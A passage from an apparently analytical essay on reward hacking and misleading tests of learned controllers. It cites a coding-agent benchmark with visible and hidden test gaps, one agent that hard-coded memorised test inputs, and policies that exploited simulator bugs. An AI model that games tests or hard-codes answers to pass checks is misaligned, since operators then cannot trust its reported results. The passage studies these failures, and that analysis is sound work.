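The stronger reply is that a controller can pass a test without gaming it and the result can still mislead. On the merging road, a small policy network would have passed any test of commute times, but a larger one trained on the same reward would have failed. Wider use can cause the same problem, as with the nine selfish senders on one queue, where each objective works well when its sender is alone. An operator therefore has to repeat the tests whenever the controller becomes more capable or more widely used, even if nobody has changed the formula.

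*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for both sides. It gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. Visible tests checked single features, and hidden tests checked those features in combinations the instructions required. Nearly all agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden results, as the tuning view would predict. But the gap never disappeared, and further rounds of work did not reliably reduce it. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000.

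Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong. One agent did write a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, but a program whose parts fail to work together may just be unfinished. However, an operator who relies on the visible tests can't tell the two cases apart.

There is less evidence from systems in everyday use. Pan and colleagues cite YouTube's emphasis on watch time, which harmed user satisfaction, but that case does not involve delay. Overfull modem buffers affected real households, but hand-written rules caused them. The kernel exploits ran on real chips, but during training and benchmarking rather than in everyday use. All the traffic results come from simulation, and the studies of remedies reuse one merging road and much the same proxy, so they do not independently confirm that such failures are common. Simulators can also have bugs that policies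 exploit. In the video game, some policies used a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could not crash. The sudden drops in true reward, which are the main reason to distrust a test on a weaker controller, have so far appeared only in simulations of this kind.
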